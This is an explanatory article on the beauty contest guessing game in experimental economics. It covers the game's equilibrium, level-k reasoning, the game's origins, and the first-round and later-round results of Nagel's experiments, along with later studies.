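# The beauty contest experiments of Nagel, Duffy and Bosch-Domènech, and the evidence for level-1 and level-2 play

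## The guessing game, its equilibrium and its origin

Economists use the guessing game, or beauty contest game, to study how people reason about one another's reasoning. Each player names a number from 0 to 100 without knowing the others' numbers. The player whose number is closest to a fixed fraction, often two thirds, of the average of all the numbers wins. If every player were perfectly rational, and everyone knew this of everyone else, they would all name 0, but people in experiments rarely do. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the early 1990s, first guesses clustered near 33 and 22, the numbers a player reaches by starting at 50 and taking one or two steps of reasoning.

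Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, reported those sessions. Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental 'Beauty Contest' Games*, tested versions of the game that used the median or the maximum instead of the average. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared laboratory results with thousands of entries from newspaper readers. That work appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2002. It is hard to tell from a guess of 33 whether the player could reason no further, or could but doubted that the others would.

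### The rules and the solution

The organiser announces the multiplier, p, before play begins. All players then choose a number at the same time, and the target is p times the average choice. The player closest to the target wins a fixed prize, tied winners split it, and everyone else gets nothing. In an example the economist Richard Thaler gave *Financial Times* readers in 1997, five people choose 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The average is 30, two thirds of it is 20, and the person who chose 20 wins.

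The prize does not depend on the winning number, so players cannot increase it by working together. Nagel stressed this in an article for Expernomics (1999), a newsletter about classroom experiments in economics. In many other games, people depart from the theory because they care about fairness or hope to cooperate. Neither motive applies here, so Nagel attributed departures from 0 to "pure bounded rationality", or limited reasoning. This interpretation is a little too strong, since a player can still choose 100 as a joke, but it explains much of the game's appeal to experimenters.

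When p = 2/3, the target cannot exceed 66.67 because the average cannot exceed 100. Any guess above 66.67 is therefore too high, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a guess weakly dominated because it never does better than 66.67 and sometimes does worse. If fourteen other players all guess 70, a guess of 66.67 wins and a guess of 80 loses. If the fourteen all guess 100, either guess wins, which is why the dominance is only weak.

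Now suppose every player sees this. Nobody then guesses above 66.67, so the average cannot exceed 66.67 and the target cannot exceed two thirds of that, 44.44. Guesses between 44.44 and 66.67 are now dominated too. The next ceiling is 29.63, then 19.75, then 13.17. After n rounds of this iterated elimination, the highest surviving guess is 100 × (2/3)^n. The ceiling drops below 1 in the twelfth round. It never reaches 0, but it eventually falls below every positive number, so only 0 survives.

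Each round of elimination after the first requires a further belief about the other players. A player only has to be rational herself to avoid guesses above 66.67. To rule out guesses above 44.44, she must also believe that the others are rational, and to rule out guesses above 29.63, she must believe that they think everyone is rational. Reaching 0 requires common knowledge of rationality, which means that all players are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end.

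Everyone naming 0 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Nagel proves this by contradiction. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which someone names a positive number, and let k be the highest number named. The average is at most k, so the target is below k. A player who names k can therefore improve her chances by naming a lower number, which means this is not an equilibrium. The same argument applies if players randomise, with k as the highest number that anyone picks with positive probability.

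For example, if fifteen players all name 30, the target is 20 and each receives a fifteenth of the prize, but a player who switches to 29 wins all of it. If everyone names 0, no one can go lower, and a lone player who switches to 10 raises the average only to 0.67 and the target to 0.44, and so loses to the other fourteen. Everyone naming 0 remains the solution when the same people play several rounds.

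Small changes to the rules do alter the equilibrium. If players may name only whole numbers, all naming 1 is an equilibrium, as is all naming 0. With everyone at 1 the target is 0.67, and no whole number is closer to it than 1. A player in a group of fifteen who drops to 0 lowers the target to 0.62, which is still nearer to 1, so she loses. In a group of three she would win, because the target would fall to 0.44. Nagel and colleagues point out that the number of extra equilibria grows as p rises. With p = 0.9, there is an equilibrium with everyone at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. With p = 1/2 there are no extra equilibria, since a single player who drops from 1 to 0 brings the target just under one half and wins.

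The equilibrium also depends on the lower end of the range. The Spanish business daily *Expansión* asked its readers for a number from 1 to 100, so everyone chooses 1 in equilibrium. Elimination reaches this equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, twelve for p = 2/3.

The equilibria change when the multiplier is above 1. With p = 4/3, if a group settles on any number strictly between 0 and 100, each member has a reason to guess slightly higher, and everyone naming 100 becomes an equilibrium. Everyone naming 0 is still an equilibrium if the group has more than 2p members, but Duffy and Nagel note that it disappears if the range starts even slightly above 0. No guess is dominated in this version, so elimination cannot begin.

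### The other route down, and the levels

In Expernomics, Nagel described a line of reasoning that starts from 50 instead of 100, and she found that it described actual guesses better than iterated elimination. A first-time player who knows nothing about the others has no reason to think one number more likely than another, so she expects an average of 50. Her best reply is two thirds of 50, or 33.33. If the others reason the same way, the average will be 33.33 and her best reply is 22.22. The next two steps give 14.81 and 9.88.

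These steps of iterated best reply define the levels of reasoning. A level-0 player picks a number arbitrarily or picks 50. A level-1 player assumes the others are level 0 and guesses 33.33. A level-2 player assumes they are level 1 and guesses 22.22, and a level-3 player assumes they are level 2 and guesses 14.81. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × p^k, so with p = 1/2, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess 25, 12.5 and 6.25.

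Later writers use "level k" for what Nagel called "iteration step" k in her 1995 article and Duffy and Nagel called "depth of reasoning". Duffy and Nagel compute the depth d of every guess by solving guess = 50 × p^d. With p = 2/3, a first guess of 30 has a depth of about 1.26, and they would count it with level 1.

| Step | Iterated elimination: highest guess left | Iterated best reply: the guess |
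|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.67 | 33.33 |
| 2 | 44.44 | 22.22 |
| 3 | 29.63 | 14.81 |
| 4 | 19.75 | 9.88 |
| without end | 0 | 0 |

Each round of elimination sets only an upper limit on guesses. After two rounds, a player knows to guess no higher than 44.44, which still allows 40, 20 or 3. Best reply gives a single number at each step, so it predicts that guesses will cluster at particular numbers, which an experimenter can check.

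Nagel picked p = 2/3 for some of her sessions to distinguish iterated elimination, which starts from 100, from iterated best reply, which starts from 50. When p is 1/2, elimination gives 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 and best reply gives 50, 25 and 12.5, so a cluster of guesses at 25 fits either procedure. When p is 2/3, the two sequences both approach 0 but share no numbers.

The two routes differ more in the beliefs behind them than in the numbers they produce. A player who eliminates guesses on the others' behalf assumes that they are rational, while a level-1 player attributes no rationality to them. If she expects guesses spread evenly from 0 to 100, she expects a third of the group to name numbers above 66.67. A level-2 player thinks that everyone else takes exactly one step. Players at every level believe they are "just one step ahead of the others", as Nagel puts it in *The economic engineer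 comes to the Keynesian Beauty Contest*, a profile by the Barcelona School of Economics, though they cannot all be right.

A single guess does not always reveal which beliefs produced it. A guess of 33.33 is below 44.44, so it is consistent with two rounds of elimination, even though a level-1 player who makes it has eliminated nothing. A player can also reach 22.22 by combining the two kinds of reasoning. She rules out numbers above 66.67 for everyone, assumes the others' guesses are spread evenly over the remaining numbers, expects an average of 33.33, and guesses two thirds of that.

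Real players do mix them. An eighth-grade class in Göttingen entered a version of the game in the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, and Nagel published the class's account of how it chose its number in Expernomics. About half the pupils wanted to send in their favourite numbers. One objected that nothing above 66 2/3 could win, which is the first round of elimination. Another proposed multiplying 33 1/3 by 2/3 twice, which gives the level-3 choice. The pupil who had ruled out the high numbers replied that one could keep multiplying, and the class found that the results only got smaller. Some gave up. The rest agreed on a very small number but could not agree on how many other readers would have noticed the same thing. One girl argued that people who read such a magazine must be fairly sophisticated. The class sent in 0.0228623, which is close to the result of multiplying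 50 by 2/3 nineteen times.

### A player's own guess counts too

The level numbers contain a small simplification. A player who expects the others to average 50 and names 33.33 pulls the overall average below 50, and the target falls with it. To land on the target exactly, she has to allow for her own guess. With M players, an average of a among the others and her own guess g, she needs

g = p × ((M − 1) × a + g) / M

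and solving for g gives

g = a × p(M − 1) / (M − p).

For 15 players and p = 2/3, the factor is about 0.651 instead of 0.667, which puts level 1 at 32.6, level 2 at 21.2 and level 3 at 13.8. The correction is negligible among thousands of newspaper readers, but in a group of three it lowers level 1 to 28.6. With two players the lower guess always wins, so guessing 0 is safe whatever the other player does. Nagel kept to 50 × p^k because the difference is small in her groups of 15 to 18 and she saw no indication that her subjects tried to calculate the exact best reply.

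More important for the theory, a player can win without hitting the target, just by being the closest to it. If fourteen others all name exactly 50, any guess from about 13.4 to just under 50 wins the whole prize. A player has a reason to choose 33.33 in particular only if the others' guesses are scattered, so that one of them may well fall near the target. So it matters whether level 0 means "50" or "anything at all, with a mean of 50". Nagel's 1995 article defines it as the number 50 but allows for both interpretations, and Nagel and colleagues adopt the scattered version. Scatter at level 0 does not solve the problem at level 2, where the imagined opponents all name 33.33 and many guesses besides 22.22 would beat them. The model gets its sharp predictions by assuming that players aim at the target itself.

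### Keynes's newspaper contest

The name "beauty contest" comes from *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), in which John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition. Entrants had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the one whose choice came nearest to the average preference of all entrants. A shrewd entrant ignores her own taste and looks for the faces that the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes wrote that people reach the third degree when they try to anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and added, "there are some, I believe, who practice the fourth, fifth and higher degrees."

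This is recognisably the idea of levels, but Keynes's contest could not have measured them. Its entrants try to match the average itself, which amounts to p = 1. A level-1 player who expects an average of 50 then names 50, as does a player at any higher level, so an experimenter who sees a guess of 50 can't tell how the player reached it. Elimination rules out no guesses, since 100 times 1 is 100. Any number is an equilibrium, because if all the players name it, nobody gains by changing their guess. Duffy and Nagel give this as their reason for choosing values of p other than 1. With a multiplier of 2/3, each level leads to a different number, so a guess gives some evidence of the player's depth of reasoning.

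It also changes the economics of the story. Nagel's example in Expernomics is a shareholder who wants to sell just before the average shareholder does, when the price is at its peak. If everyone has the same plan, the moment of sale moves earlier and earlier. This is the "unraveling" in the title of her 1995 article, and it does not occur in Keynes's photograph contest.

### From a puzzle magazine to the laboratory

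The numerical game began as a tiebreaker. In 1981 the French games and puzzle magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* held a competition that drew almost 15,000 readers, and 4,078 of them tied for first place. The chief editor, Alain Ledoux, sent these winners a letter with new puzzles. To avoid another mass tie, he ended the letter by asking them to choose a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000,000. The winner would be the person whose number was closest to two thirds of the average.

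The average guess was 134,822,738.26, which made the target 89,881,825.51, or 8.99% of the maximum. Bühren and Frank, in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, note that this is much lower than first-round results usually are, and they attribute the difference to selection. Ledoux's entrants had already solved a series of hard puzzles and knew that all their rivals had too. They would therefore be better reasoners than usual and would also expect better reasoning from everyone else. Both effects would lower guesses, but the contest results cannot show how much each contributed.

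Economists later took up the game without knowing where it came from. In 2009, Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank ran their online contest for more than 6,000 chess players, one of whom turned out to be Ledoux. In *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest*, Bühren, Frank and Nagel (2012) call Ledoux the game's forgotten inventor.

The game spread among theorists through a 1986 textbook by Hervé Moulin, a French game theorist, who used it to explain rationalizability. This concept requires a player's choice to be a best reply to some belief about the others that treats them as rational. Nagel, Bühren and Frank (2017), in *Inspired and inspiring*, describe Moulin as central to the initial inspiration for the experiments. Mario Henrique Simonsen, a Brazilian economist, also mentioned the game in 1988 as an illustration of theory.

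Nagel first played the guessing game as a student, when the French economist Roger Guesnerie used it as a demonstration in a game theory class. Thinking over her own reasoning during the game made her want to run a careful experiment. According to her curriculum vitae, she did her doctoral studies at the University of Bonn from 1989 to 1994 under Reinhard Selten, a game theorist and pioneer of laboratory experiments in economics. She ran her first sessions with Bonn undergraduates. *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing*, an early write-up that appeared as a Bonn discussion paper, already proposed that players come in types, each of which takes a finite number of steps of reasoning in the first round.

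## First-round guesses in Nagel's experiment

In the experiment Nagel published in 1995, 166 students played the guessing game in ten sessions. Three sessions used p = 1/2, four used p = 2/3 and three used p = 4/3. Each student took part in only one session, and so played with only one value of p. The first guesses, made before the students had seen any results, are the main evidence that people begin this game with one or two steps of reasoning.

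### How the sessions ran

Each group of 15 to 18 students sat in a large classroom, too far apart to talk. Each student had an instruction sheet, a response card for each round and an optional sheet for written explanations. An experimenter read the instructions aloud and answered questions about the rules. The students knew from the start that the same group would play four rounds. After each round, the experimenter collected the cards and wrote all the numbers on the blackboard without names, followed by their average and p times the average.

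The winner of each round received 20 German marks (DM), then about $13, and everyone received 5 DM for attending. A session lasted about 45 minutes. With four prizes shared among a group of 16, the average student earned about 10 DM, including the attendance fee. A player who expects to lose anyway gives up nothing by guessing 100, and Nagel suspected that the all-or-nothing prize might lead some players to make unreasonable guesses.

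Nagel chose p = 1/2 to keep the arithmetic simple. She used p = 2/3 to check whether players start their reasoning at 50 or at 100, and p = 4/3 to see what people do when best replies lead upwards and no guess is dominated. She ran no sessions with p = 1 because other experimenters had already studied similar games.

Nagel analysed the first round separately from the other three. In the first round, players can base their expectations only on the rules, whereas from the second round on they have also seen the previous results. The students knew they would meet the same opponents again, so a calculating player might have used her first guess to influence later rounds. In a group of 16, however, she would have to change her guess by 16 points to move the average by one. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of the field by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012),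 therefore treats Nagel's first-round guesses as genuine initial responses.

### What the students guessed

| | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Students | 48 | 67 | 51 |
| Mean first guess | 27.05 | 36.73 | 60.12 |
| Median first guess | 17 | 33 | 66 |
| p times the mean | 13.5 | 24.5 | 80.2 |
| Level-1 guess | 25 | 33.33 | 66.67 |
| Level-2 guess | 12.5 | 22.22 | 88.89 |

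No student chose 0 in the seven sessions with p below 1, and only 6% chose a number below 10. With p = 4/3, where the equilibria are 0 and 100, only 10% chose 99, 100 or 1. The medians for p = 2/3 and p = 4/3 were almost exactly the level-1 guesses, and the median for p = 1/2 was between the level-1 and level-2 guesses. When p was below 1, a minority of high guesses pulled the means above the medians.

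Guesses would be similar for p = 1/2 and p = 2/3 if players either chose the equilibrium, which is 0 in both cases, or picked numbers at random. Nagel compared the sessions with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the guesses from two groups together and gives the probability that one group would rank so much lower by chance. Guesses were lower with p = 1/2 than with p = 2/3 (significant at the 0.001 level), and lower with p = 2/3 than with p = 4/3 (significant at the 0.0001 level). She concluded that many players take the multiplier into account. A much smaller experiment might have missed these differences, because guesses varied widely between sessions. The three sessions with p = 1/2 had medians of 17, 30 and 14, while one of the sessions with p = 2/3 had a median of 28.

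Few students made dominated guesses. With p = 1/2, 6% guessed above 50 and 8% guessed exactly 50, the highest number that is not dominated. With p = 2/3, 10% guessed above 67 and 6% guessed 66 or 67. If the guesses had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, about half would have been dominated with p = 1/2 and about a third with p = 2/3.

Most of the students may have avoided dominated guesses by working through the first round of elimination. Nagel allowed for another explanation, that they started from a number that kept their guesses out of the dominated range. A player who expects an average of 50 and multiplies it by p guesses 50 × p, which is half of the dominance limit of 100 × p, without needing to think about dominance.

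An eye-tracking experiment in Heidelberg gives some support to this second explanation. Müller and Schwieren (2011), in *More than Meets the Eye*, had 39 students play six rounds without feedback, each with a different p. Two thirds of the students made a dominated guess when p was 0.125 (any number above 12.5), compared with about a quarter when p was 0.5 or 0.66. Students who routinely eliminated dominated numbers would have done so at any value of p. However, everyone played the lowest values of p first, so inexperience may account for part of the difference.

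### Sorting the guesses into levels

Nearly all the students wrote whole numbers, and few guesses matched the level model's predictions exactly. Nagel therefore drew an interval around each prediction and counted the guesses inside it. For p below 1, the interval for level n runs from 50 × p^(n + 1/4) to 50 × p^(n − 1/4), with both ends rounded to the nearest whole number.

With p = 2/3, a quarter of a step means multiplying or dividing by the fourth root of 2/3, about 0.904. The level-1 prediction is 33.33, so its interval runs from 30.1 to 36.9, or 30 to 37 after rounding. The level-2 prediction is 22.22, so its interval runs from 20.1 to 24.6, or 20 to 25 after rounding.

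| | p = 1/2 | p = 2/3 | p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 42–50 | 45–50 | 50–54 |
| gap | 31–41 | 38–44 | 55–61 |
| Level 1 | 21–30 | 30–37 | 62–72 |
| gap | 16–20 | 26–29 | 73–82 |
| Level 2 | 11–15 | 20–25 | 83–92 |
| gap | 8–10 | 17–19 | 93–97 |
| Level 3 | 5–7 | 13–16 | 98–100 |

Nagel used powers of p to set her intervals because the guesses for successive levels get closer together. With p = 2/3, the step from level 0 to level 1 is almost 17 points, but the step from level 3 to level 4 is less than 5. Intervals of equal width would either be too narrow for the high guesses or overlap for the low ones. On a logarithmic scale, her intervals and the gaps between them are about the same size. By the depth measure that Duffy and Nagel used later, a guess belongs to a level if its depth is within 0.25 of the level's number. A guess of 30 has a depth of 1.26, so it counts as level 1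 only because of the rounding.

The level-0 interval stops at 50, and Nagel counted all guesses on the other side of 50 as a single group. She reports that extending the interval past 50 would not have changed her results. With p = 4/3, a third step would give 118.5, which is above the maximum guess of 100, so the top interval covers 98 to 100.

With p = 1/2 and with p = 2/3, almost half of all guesses fell in the intervals for levels 1 and 2, and few fell in the gap between them. If students had picked evenly from the whole numbers between 0 and 100, only about 15% of guesses would have fallen in those two intervals. Level 2 was the most common level when p was 1/2, with nearly 30% of guesses, and the second most common when p was 2/3, with about 25%. Only 6 to 10% of guesses, depending on p, were at level 3 or beyond. Slightly more than half of the guesses lay outside the intervals for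 levels 1 and 2, many of them near 50, above 50 or in the gaps, so the claim that people take one or two steps of reasoning describes roughly half of Nagel's students in these sessions.

A wide interval will contain many guesses even if the level model is wrong. To allow for this, Nagel considered only the guesses between level 0 and level 3 and tested whether they fell inside the intervals more often than they would if spread evenly over that range. With p = 2/3, the range runs from 13 to 50 and the intervals contain 24 of its 38 whole numbers, so an even spread would put about 63% of the guesses inside them.

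A binomial test then gives the probability of finding at least as many guesses inside the intervals as Nagel did, if each guess had only that chance of landing there. She rejected an even spread of guesses at the 5% level or better for all three values of p. Using the full range from 0 to 100 would have made the test too easy to pass. The intervals cover only about 24% of that range, so a mere tendency to guess below 50 would have counted in favour of the model.

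A preference for round numbers could still produce part of this clustering. With p = 2/3, the intervals contain all the multiples of five from 15 to 50 except 40. With p = 1/2, they contain only six of the ten multiples of five from 5 to 50, but guesses clustered in them too. Better evidence comes from the newspaper contests, in which Nagel and colleagues found that 33 and 22, neither of them round, were among the most popular entries. Later researchers replaced the fixed intervals with statistical estimates of the levels. In 1994, the economist Dale Stahl reanalysed Nagel's data with parametric tests, which assume a particular form for the distribution of guesses, and confirmed most of her conclusions.

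The clusters also count against the idea that players aim for the equilibrium and make mistakes. Errors around 0 might well produce an average of 27 or 37, but they would not produce separate peaks that shift when the experimenter changes p. Crawford and colleagues conclude that no reasonable distribution of errors fits the guesses. They compare the peaks to spectral lines that hint at the existence of a chemical element. In their view, the deviations from equilibrium are structured and reflect distinct types of player.

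### Did the students start from 50 or from 100?

All of these intervals are based on reasoning that starts at 50, which Nagel calls the reference point. Iterated elimination starts at 100, so she sorted the guesses again with 100 as the reference point to see whether it would fit the guesses equally well.

For p = 1/2, halving from 100 gives the same numbers as halving from 50, one step later. From these three sessions alone, one could describe the students as taking two or three steps from 100 instead of one or two from 50, and no statistical test on the guesses could show which description is right.

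For p = 2/3, the steps from 100 are 66.67, 44.44, 29.63 and 19.75, and Nagel found that guesses were not concentrated only around these values. The test does not sharply separate this series from the steps from 50, because 29.63 is within four points of 33.33 and 19.75 is within three points of 22.22, so a guess of 30 fits either series.

The early steps distinguish the two accounts better. If the students had started from 100 and stopped at various points, some should have stopped at 66.67 and some at 44.44. Only 6% named 66 or 67, and 44 lies in one of the gaps that Nagel's test found to be underused. A starting point of 100 would fit these guesses only if hardly anyone stopped after one or two rounds of elimination while a great many stopped after three or four.

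The sessions with p = 4/3 provide the clearest evidence on whether students started from 50 or 100. Guesses could not exceed 100, so a player who started from 100 and multiplied by 4/3 should still choose 100. Few students did, and the median was 66. Starting from 50, the first two steps lead to 66.67 and 88.89. Most guesses were above 50 when p was 4/3 and below 50 when p was 1/2 or 2/3, which also fits a starting point of 50. Nagel found both tendencies significant at the 1% level. She concluded that 100 was not a plausible starting point for most of the students, which does not rule out that a few started there.

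To Nagel, the students' written comments also seemed to support the model. They contained more exact calculations in the first round than in later ones. But the comments were optional, and the students had no financial incentive to write clearly or completely.

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, obtained stronger evidence of this kind by giving participants a financial incentive to write down their reasoning. From these accounts they inferred each person's starting point, which is the guess that person expected from a player who does not reason about the others. The starting points did not differ significantly from 50, and almost 60% of the players above level 0 started from exactly 50.

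The remaining 40% or so of guesses fall outside Nagel's intervals, but some of them could come from the same one-step reasoning that level-1 players use. With p = 2/3, a player who expects the others to average 40 and takes one step guesses 26.67, which lies in the gap between the intervals for levels 1 and 2.

Burchardi and Penczynski also estimate that about a third of participants did not reason strategically at all. If a third of Nagel's students had scattered their guesses evenly from 0 to 100, about 5% of all guesses with p = 2/3 would have landed in the level-1 and level-2 intervals by chance, which is about a tenth of the guesses she counted there.

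Eye movements give weaker evidence about the starting point. Müller and Schwieren showed students a line marked from 0 to 100 while the students chose their numbers. In the round with p = 0.66, students' eyes settled near 50 four or five times on average, and near 100 only about 0.3 times. But before each round the students had looked at a mark in the middle of the screen, exactly where 50 then appeared, and Müller and Schwieren acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to 50. The mark does not as easily explain why students so rarely looked near 100, though a player can think about 100 without looking at it.

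### Level 2 was close to the winning guess

When p was below 1, level-2 guesses were close to the best guess. Across all the sessions with p = 1/2, the best guess was about 13.5, inside the level-2 interval of 11 to 15. Across the sessions with p = 2/3, it was about 25, at the upper edge of the level-2 interval of 20 to 25. Nagel observed that many players therefore chose almost optimally, given the others' guesses.

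The students competed within individual sessions, and the pattern also holds in most of these. Multiplying each session's average by p gives targets of 11.9, 16.6 and 12.1 for p = 1/2, and 26.5, 25.1, 21.9 and 24.3 for p = 2/3. Five of the seven targets fall in the level-2 interval, and the other two, 16.6 and 26.5, are just above it.

| First guess with p = 2/3 | Distance from the four session targets |
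|---|---|
| 33 (level 1) | 6.5 to 11.1 too high |
| 22 (level 2) | 0.1 too high to 4.5 too low |
| 15 (level 3) | 6.9 to 11.5 too low |
| 0 (equilibrium) | 21.9 to 26.5 too low |

A student who reasoned further would have guessed farther from the target, and the equilibrium guess was the worst of these four. Only the closest guess won the prize. If a quarter of a group of 17 reasoned at level 2, about four students would have guessed within a few points of each other, but a guess in that range still had a good chance of winning.

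Level 2 did well because the average guess was close to level 1. With p = 2/3, the average was 36.73, a little above the level-1 guess of 33.33, so the best reply was a little above the level-2 guess of 22.22. A player who predicted the group's behaviour perfectly would have named almost the same number as one who mechanically took two steps and stopped. An experimenter can therefore learn very little about the limits of a student's ability from a guess of 22 or 25.

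This was partly luck, because it depended on the multiplier. When p was 4/3, the average guess was 60.12, so the best guess was about 80. A level-1 guess of 67 was about 13 points too low, and a level-2 guess of 89 was about 9 points too high.

### What a single guess leaves open

Nagel's first-round data contain one number from each student, from which the experimenter has to infer how that student reasoned. Crawford and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the design for studying how people think, because many rules can lead to the same number. The wide range of possible guesses reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A game with only two or three choices would reveal even less.

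One rival to iterated best reply is the mixed rule of eliminating high numbers first and then giving a best reply to an even spread over the rest. It produces the same peaks. After k rounds of elimination the numbers from 0 to 100 × p^k remain, so the player guesses

p × (0 + 100 × p^k) / 2 = 50 × p^(k + 1)

which is exactly the guess of a player at level k + 1. The match holds for every p below 1, so an experimenter cannot separate the two rules by switching from 1/2 to 2/3.

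Nagel's comparison of 50 with 100 does not exclude this rule either. It is evidence against the idea that players name the highest number that survives elimination, but a player who has eliminated the numbers above 44.44 has no particular reason to name 44.44. Crawford and colleagues note that theorists often cite the guessing game as evidence that people explicitly perform iterated elimination, although level-k reasoning fits the results equally well.

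The sessions with p = 4/3 help a little to distinguish best reply from the mixed rule. No guess is dominated in that version, so a player who follows the mixed rule has nothing to eliminate and always guesses 66.67. Only a further round of best reply leads to 88.89. Nagel found that levels 1 and 2 both played a significant role whatever the value of p, which favours best reply, although these sessions had only 51 students.

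A more decisive comparison needs several guesses from each person. In an experiment that Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford published in 2006, 88 subjects each played 16 two-person guessing games. The limits and multipliers varied between games and between players, so the competing rules predicted different sequences of guesses. For 43 subjects, a single rule predicted the guess to within half a point in at least seven games. Of these, 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 the equilibrium. Crawford and colleagues conclude that few subjects, if any, followed the mixed rule. Subjects faced only one opponent in each game, so the results may not hold in a classroom of 16, but they make iterated best reply the more likely explanation of Nagel's peaks.

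A guess of 33 raises a different problem. Both rules treat it as a best reply to random play, but Yves Breitmoser showed in 2010 that 50 × p is not in general the best reply to players who choose evenly from the whole range, and that the difference is considerable in small groups. A student who guesses 33 has more likely taken two thirds of the average she expects than calculated her exact chances of being closest. She may expect an average of 50 because she has not thought about the others' reasoning, or because she has and holds a low opinion of it.

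Müller and Schwieren looked for the second kind of player in their eye-tracking data. They counted a decision as "sophisticated" if the student's gaze moved down the number line in steps, went below the number she finally chose, and then came back up. About 21% of all decisions showed this pattern, as did 33% of the decisions classified as level 1 by the number chosen. They interpret this as evidence that these students had reasoned further than their guesses suggested, then returned to a higher number because they expected the others to reason less far.

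That interpretation is plausible, but it gives only weak support for reading a guess of 33 in Nagel's sessions the same way. The equipment could locate a student's gaze only to about the nearest ten on the number line, and a glance at 10 need not mean that she considered choosing it. Also, 47 of the 50 sophisticated decisions came in the first two rounds, when p was 0.125 and 0.2 and the level-1 guesses were 6.25 and 10. Low numbers attract attention in such games. Müller and Schwieren suggest that the students worked out their approach early and then reused it, which would explain why the pattern almost vanished by the time p reached 0.5 and 0.66. But the students may just as well have stopped looking at low numbers because the higher multipliers no longer led to them.

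## Falling guesses in later rounds: learning or deeper reasoning

After the first round, Nagel's students played three more with the same opponents. When p was below 1, their guesses fell towards 0. The medians for the four sessions with p = 2/3 were:

| Session | Median, round 1 | Median, round 4 | Average fall per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 10 | 33% |
| 5 | 35 | 3 | 56% |
| 6 | 28 | 8 | 34% |
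| 7 | 33 | 8 | 38% |

The students' guesses could fall towards the equilibrium without any deeper reasoning, because by the second round they had seen everyone's numbers on the blackboard. A player who took two thirds of 50 in round one can guess lower in round two by applying the same reasoning to the last average.

Guesses could have fallen this far even if the students never reasoned more deeply than they did at the start. The average first guess in these sessions was 36.7. If every student then named two thirds of the previous average, the guesses in the next three rounds would be 24.5, 16.3 and 10.9. If every student took two steps instead, multiplying the previous average by 4/9, the guesses would be 16.3, 7.3 and 3.2. The actual medians in round four ranged from 3 to 10, close to the range of 3.2 to 10.9 from these two calculations.

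With p = 4/3, guesses rose, and most students ended at an equilibrium. In round four, 68% chose 100, up from at most 10% in round one. This rise doesn't require deeper reasoning either. One step up from the average first guess of 60.1 is 80.2, and one step up from 80.2 is 106.9, which is above the maximum of 100. A player who takes one step each round reaches 100 by round three, and one who takes two steps reaches it by round two. When p is below 1, a fixed number of steps removes a fixed proportion of the last average, so guesses keep shrinking without reaching 0.

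### Measuring depth from the last average

Guesses could fall in later rounds because players reasoned more deeply or because they started from a lower number. To separate the two, Nagel used the previous round's average as the reference point instead of 50, so a level-k guess is that average times p^k. In session 4, where p was 2/3, the first-round average was 39.7. In round two, a level-1 player would therefore guess 26.5, a level-2 player 17.6 and a level-3 player 11.8. A student who guessed 22 in both rounds would drop from level 2 to about level 1.5, because 22 is now about halfway between the level-1 and level-2 guesses.

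In the sessions with p = 2/3, the most common level stayed at 2, which accounted for 31.3% of guesses in round two, 46.2% in round three and 47.8% in round four. If students had added one step of reasoning per round, the most common level would have risen to 3 and then to 4. Nagel therefore concluded that the depth of reasoning did not increase.

The conclusion holds for the most common level, but the rest of the distribution changed. The share of level-3 guesses grew from 11.9% (8 of 67 students) to 25.3% (17 of 67) as the sessions went on. If these were two separate groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. But they were the same students, who had also been reacting to one another, so this test is only a rough guide. By the end, levels 2 and 3 together made up almost three quarters of the guesses. Nagel also found that the shift towards level 2 was significant,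 which was a move upwards for students who began at level 0 or 1.

Students had a good reason to stop at level 2. As long as the average falls by about a third each round, the next average will be about two thirds of the last one, and the target will be two thirds of that, which is the level-2 guess. A student who reasoned further would have guessed too low, just as in the first round.

The later guesses are also weaker evidence of how students reasoned than the first ones. Nagel repeated her interval test for rounds two to four and could not show that guesses still clustered around the predicted numbers. "Level 2" in these rounds therefore means a range of guesses somewhat below half of the previous round's average, and a student could choose a number in that range without calculating two steps. The students' comments also contained fewer exact calculations in later rounds, which is consistent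 with this interpretation.

### Learning direction theory

Nagel offered a simpler account of what individual students did after seeing the results. It uses the adjustment factor, a player's guess divided by that round's reference point. According to learning direction theory, associated with her supervisor Reinhard Selten, players move their factor towards the one that would have won the last round. The theory predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

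In session 4, for example, the average in round one was 39.7 and the target was 26.5, so the best factor was 26.5 / 50 = 0.53. A player who guessed 33 had a factor of 0.66, which was too high, so the theory predicts that she will lower it in round two. The reference point is then 39.7, so lowering her factor means guessing less than 0.66 × 39.7, or about 26. A guess of 20 gives a factor of 0.50, as the theory predicts, but a guess of 30 raises her factor to 0.76 and contradicts the theory, even though it is lower than her first guess.

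A player who guessed 15 in the same round had a factor of 0.30, which was too low. The theory predicts that she will raise it in round two, and any guess above 11.9 does so. A guess of 13 would therefore fit the theory, even though it is lower than her previous guess.

Nagel found that 73% of the changes in guesses went in the predicted direction. A simple tendency to decrease, whatever had happened in the last round, accounted for only 58%. This suggests that students were responding to their own results and not just guessing lower each time.

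The 73% is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, however, because players who learn nothing could produce a similar figure. If players picked a new factor at random every round, always from the same distribution, someone with an unusually high factor would probably pick a lower one next time, and vice versa. When the best factor is the median of the distribution, a player above it has, on average, three quarters of the distribution below her, and the reverse holds for a player below it. So 75% of all changes would go the way that learning direction theory predicts. If three quarters of the players were above the best factor, the figure would still be 69%.

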